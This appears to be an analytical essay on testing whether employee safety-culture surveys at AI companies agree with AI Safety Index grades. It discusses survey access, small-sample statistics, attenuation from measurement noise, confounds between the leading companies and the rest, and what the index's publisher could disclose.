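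An older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), received responses from 51 of the 92 experts it was sent to at AI companies, universities and civil society organizations. It asked how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AI companies should do. Their answers don't show what the companies actually do, since an engineer can agree that her company should listen to dissent even if her own manager doesn't.

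Journalists have come closer to describing daily life inside the companies. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report on workers' safety concerns. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) included accounts from a dozen employees at several companies of private chats and dinners about the risks of AI. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon's comments were "what we've all been saying". People who talk to reporters may not be typical of their colleagues, though.

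The group chat also shows how much a survey's results depend on its wording. Anthropic would do badly on a question about whether staff worry about the technology, although that isn't a question about safety culture. It might do well on a safety culture question about whether staff tell each other about their worries.

### Getting access to staff

Researchers can reach staff through their employers. A company can supply a full list of its employees, which lets researchers draw a random sample and report how many people answered. But the company can refuse, and employees may suspect that their managers will see the results.

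The other way is to recruit employees without going through their company, as AIWI does. No company can then block the survey, but the researchers don't know who ignored the invitation. They also have to check that anonymous respondents work where they claim to. To do this, AIWI asks trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer and looks for contradictory answers. AIWI promises on its page to collect no metadata but also describes monitoring "metadata on survey completion", which might put off a cautious employee.

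A university could combine the two by drawing its sample from the company's list and keeping the answers on its own servers. It would need a written agreement that it can publish the results whatever they are, and that employees may answer freely. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could affect some forms of public disclosure, with exceptions for internal reports and reports to regulators. Answering a university survey falls under neither exception, so without explicit permission an OpenAI employee might reasonably wonder whether it is allowed.

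### The basic test

Suppose all nine companies agree to take part. Employees rate the same twenty statements on a five-point scale. The researchers average each person's answers, then average the people at each company, and correlate the nine company averages with the nine overall scores from the index. To judge whether a correlation *r* across *n* companies could be chance, they calculate

t = *r*√(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

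With nine companies, *t* must exceed 2.36 to be significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation above about 0.67.

Even a significant result would be vague. Researchers usually work out the uncertainty of a correlation by converting it to

z = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). A correlation of 0.70 gives a *z* of 0.87 with a standard error of 0.41. Converted back, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. The survey and the index might have almost nothing in common, or they might agree almost perfectly.

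The threshold rises quickly if companies refuse.

| Companies surveyed | Number | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| All those in the Summer 2026 edition | 9 | 0.67 |
| All except Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 6 | 0.81 |
| Those in both the index and AIWI's survey | 5 | 0.88 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind only | 3 | 0.997 |

A test on nine companies would also miss most real links. In hospitals and nuclear plants, correlations of around 0.3 were common. If the true correlation for AI companies were also 0.3, a test on nine of them would give a significant result only about one time in eight. Researchers would need about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With nine companies, only correlations above 0.67 count as significant, so any significant positive result would be more than twice the true correlation.

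Surveying more people doesn't solve this, because it would make the nine averages more precise without adding any companies. Repeating the survey alongside several editions of the index helps only a little. Thirty pairs of results would appear to lower the threshold to 0.36, but some would come from the same companies.

### Noise in both measures

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. The standard formula for this, called attenuation, is

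observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of survey × reliability of index)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.7), or 0.45. A study of nine companies would find a statistically significant correlation only about one time in five.

Researchers can estimate the survey's reliability from the answers. For company averages it is roughly

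reliability = *B* / (*B* + *W*/*m*)

where *B* is the variance between companies, *W* is the variance between people at the same company, and *m* is the number of people who answer at each. Suppose that company averages have a true standard deviation of 0.3 on the five-point scale and individual employees differ from their company's average by 0.8. With 50 people per company the reliability is about 0.88, but with ten it is only 0.58. The formula covers random error only. If unhappy employees are more likely to respond, a larger sample will not correct the bias.

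The index's reliability is unknown because the institute doesn't publish how closely its panellists agree. Researchers therefore can't properly correct for attenuation, and they should be careful even with a good estimate of reliability. For example, dividing an observed correlation of 0.70 by √0.56 gives 0.94, but it also widens the interval to between 0.09 and 1.24, which extends past the maximum possible correlation of 1.

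### The two-group problem

Suppose somebody skips the survey and gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a 1 and the other six companies a 0. These ones and zeros correlate with the Summer 2026 scores at about 0.92.

Anything that separates the three leaders from the rest will therefore seem to agree with the index. For example, employees at famous companies may be prouder of their employer and answer every question more favourably. If such a difference between the leaders and the rest accounted for 60% of the variation in a survey's company averages, and the remaining variation was unrelated to the grades, the expected correlation would be 0.92 × √0.6, or a little over 0.7, so the survey would pass the test even if it measured only pride.

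Other measures that don't involve surveying employees about safety culture also pass this test. The number of safety publications listed for each company in the panel's evidence correlates with the overall scores at 0.95, and whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire correlates at 0.78. Both count towards the grades, which explains part of the agreement.

Language could have a similar effect. All three Chinese companies and the only French one are in the lower group. If people who answer in Chinese tend to choose the middle of the scale, or if a statement sounds harsher in French, the difference between the groups will change for reasons unrelated to safety.

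Researchers can instead test whether the survey and the grades agree among companies in the same group. With nine companies, the correlation after controlling for the two groups would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. But the groups account for 85% of the variation in the scores, so this test would rely on the remaining 15%, where errors in the grades matter most.

An easier check is to add some questions to the survey about pay and pride in the company. If those answers correlate with the grades as strongly as the safety answers do, the survey is probably measuring general goodwill toward the company. That result wouldn't be conclusive, because a company that treats its staff well may also listen to them about safety.

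### Sources shared by survey and grade

Some survey questions would guarantee agreement with the index because they ask about documents the panel has already read, such as whether the company has published a safety framework. Researchers would learn more by asking employees whether anyone on their team has used the framework to change a plan.

Staff may also know their employer's grade. An Anthropic engineer who has read that her company came first again may rate its safety work more highly, and a Mistral engineer may become either more critical or more defensive. Researchers could reduce this effect by surveying staff in the weeks between the close of evidence and the publication of the new grades, though staff may still remember the old ones. They could also ask at the end of the survey whether people know the grade, and compare those who do with those who don't.

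Once published, the survey results could also become evidence for the next edition of the index, since the institute counts a good staff survey as best practice for reporting culture. A second comparison would then be less independent, unless the institute left the results out of that edition. Companies that run their own surveys are more likely to publish good results than bad ones.

Another rating shows that a company can get credit merely for surveying its staff. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for risk culture because its safety framework, unlike the others, mentions surveying employees. According to the passage they quote, the survey covers employees' views on future developments in AI, such as capability gains and benchmark results. The answers might help with planning, but they wouldn't show whether any employees were afraid of their managers.

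A further problem with AIWI's survey is that AIWI also supports the institute's research on whistleblowing policies. If AIWI published results by company, they would not be fully independent of the governance grades, which come partly from AIWI's work. AIWI could still run a fair survey, but researchers should check that the people who analyse the answers didn't also prepare the panel's evidence.

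### When companies work on the grade

The Future of Life Institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", but a company can raise its grade in some ways that are easier than changing its culture.

For example, in *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for publishing whistleblowing policies, AIWI found that five of six companies hadn't published theirs. Anthropic has since done so, and its governance grade has risen. Outsiders can now check the policy, which is an improvement. But Anthropic released the latest version internally in February 2026, so its employees didn't need the public copy to read it. A staff survey might have found no change when the policy went online. AIWI warns that it evaluates only the policies' transparency, not the culture or past retaliation.

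A correlation found in one year might therefore not hold two years later. If every company published similar policies, the grades would move closer together and random error would account for more of the remaining differences. In the pessimistic version of the earlier illustration, the overall scores had a reliability of 0.83. If their spread halved while the panel's errors stayed the same size, the reliability would fall to about 0.32.

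Staff could also feel pressure to answer the survey favorably. Once companies knew that investors or journalists were comparing staff answers with the grades, a manager might remind the team how much depended on a good result. Researchers would do better to promise at the start, as AIWI does, that they won't rank companies, even if they need company averages for their own analysis.

### Narrower uses of the grades

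A single correlation with the overall scores would show little, so survey designers could use smaller parts of the index or ask more specific questions.

| Use | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Governance & Accountability grade alone | Whether staff answers agree with the panel's view of accountability and reporting |
| Reporting culture evidence alone | Whether staff are more afraid where there are known cases of retaliation |
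| Known-groups comparison | Whether the survey detects a difference that researchers predicted beforehand |
| Change within one company | Whether staff notice when a policy or a leader changes |
| Disagreement between grade and survey | Where to investigate further |

Even the grading scale for governance, the closest of the six domains to safety culture, describes structures. An A requires "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels" with strong whistleblowing, legal and oversight systems, and none of the five grade descriptions mentions what employees experience. A survey that agreed with the governance grades would almost certainly agree with the overall scores too, because the two correlate at 0.97 when the published letters are converted to numbers. The correlation is this high partly because governance makes up one sixth of the overall score.

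The reporting culture evidence has no separate grade, so researchers would have to score it themselves. Two people who hadn't seen the survey results could read the nine entries separately and rate how safe it looks to speak up at each company. They could leave out cases unrelated to AI and, as the institute advises, give events from the past 24 months twice the weight of older ones. But DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no recorded cases, which leaves six companies. Some of the remaining evidence is also hard to score. xAI's entry describes employees who leaked documents about a project that asked more than 200 staff to film their faces to train its chatbot. They may have gone to the press because they were afraid to complain internally, or because they had complained and nobody listened.

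A known-groups comparison tests whether a survey separates groups that ought to differ. The obvious groups are the three leaders and the other six companies. If survey results were unrelated to the grades, those three would take the top three places by chance one time in 84, so finding them there would be statistically significant. But the two-group problem would return, because the leaders differ from the other companies in many ways.

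A prediction about one company can be more useful. Meta scored 10 for staff training in the institute's analysis of whistleblowing policies and was the only company to score above 0. Researchers could predict that more people at Meta than elsewhere would know how to report a concern, but that its dispute with a former executive would make them more reluctant to report one. General pride in the company could hardly explain both results. If staff at Meta knew no more than others about reporting, either the training doesn't work or the survey question is bad.

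A large staff is most useful for studying change within one company. If 60% of 400 randomly chosen employees say in one year that they would report a senior manager, and 70% of another 400 say so the next year, the difference is about three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic's latest policy created a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate its safety framework. Surveys before and after such a change could show whether employees had heard of it and would use it.

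These changes are harder to check against the grades. If eight companies took part twice, the survey result and the grade would move in the same direction at seven or more of them about 3.5% of the time by chance, so that much agreement would be fairly good evidence. But the overall scores of the three leaders moved by no more than 0.07 points between the last two editions, and changes that small would mean little whether or not they matched the survey.

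The most practical use of the comparison may be to find differences between the index and the survey, because this doesn't require many companies. If a company has a good governance grade but its staff are afraid to speak, researchers can interview employees and ask what happened the last time somebody used the official channel. If a company has an F but its staff feel safe, researchers can ask to see internal rules that the company never published. They would also have to consider whether employees were flattering their employer.

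Anthropic and OpenAI may already deserve this kind of attention. They had the two highest overall scores in Summer 2026. In November, however, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. This doesn't prove the grades wrong, since the panel gave both companies only a D+ for Existential Safety, and people who care a lot about safety may be the quickest to raise an alarm. A survey could establish how common these fears are and whether managers act on them.

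### What the institute could publish

The institute already has some of the information that would make such comparisons more useful:

- **Individual grades without names.** Each panellist could have a random code, so that readers could calculate how closely the panel agrees and whether some people are stricter than others. With only seven panellists, a code used in every domain might reveal who somebody is. New codes for each domain would protect them better, but would hide whether one person's opinion of a company carries over from domain to domain.

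- **Numerical domain scores.** These would separate the four companies that got an F for governance in Summer 2026.

- **Notes on weighting.** The grading sheets invite panellists to explain how they weighted the indicators. The institute could publish these notes, or summarise them if the wording would identify the author.

Grading each of the 37 indicators would mean more work, with 333 marks per edition even if only one person marked each. The institute could start with the four governance indicators, which would require 36 marks from each panellist in that domain. Survey designers could then compare staff answers with marks for reporting culture that don't also cover legal structure and written policies.

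The institute could also announce before each edition how the panel will treat staff surveys. If it agreed to keep a particular survey out of the evidence for two or three editions, researchers could publish their results and still compare them fairly with the panel's grades later. The panel would lose some of the best available evidence about reporting culture, so the institute might prefer to have a few panellists grade without the survey while the others used it.
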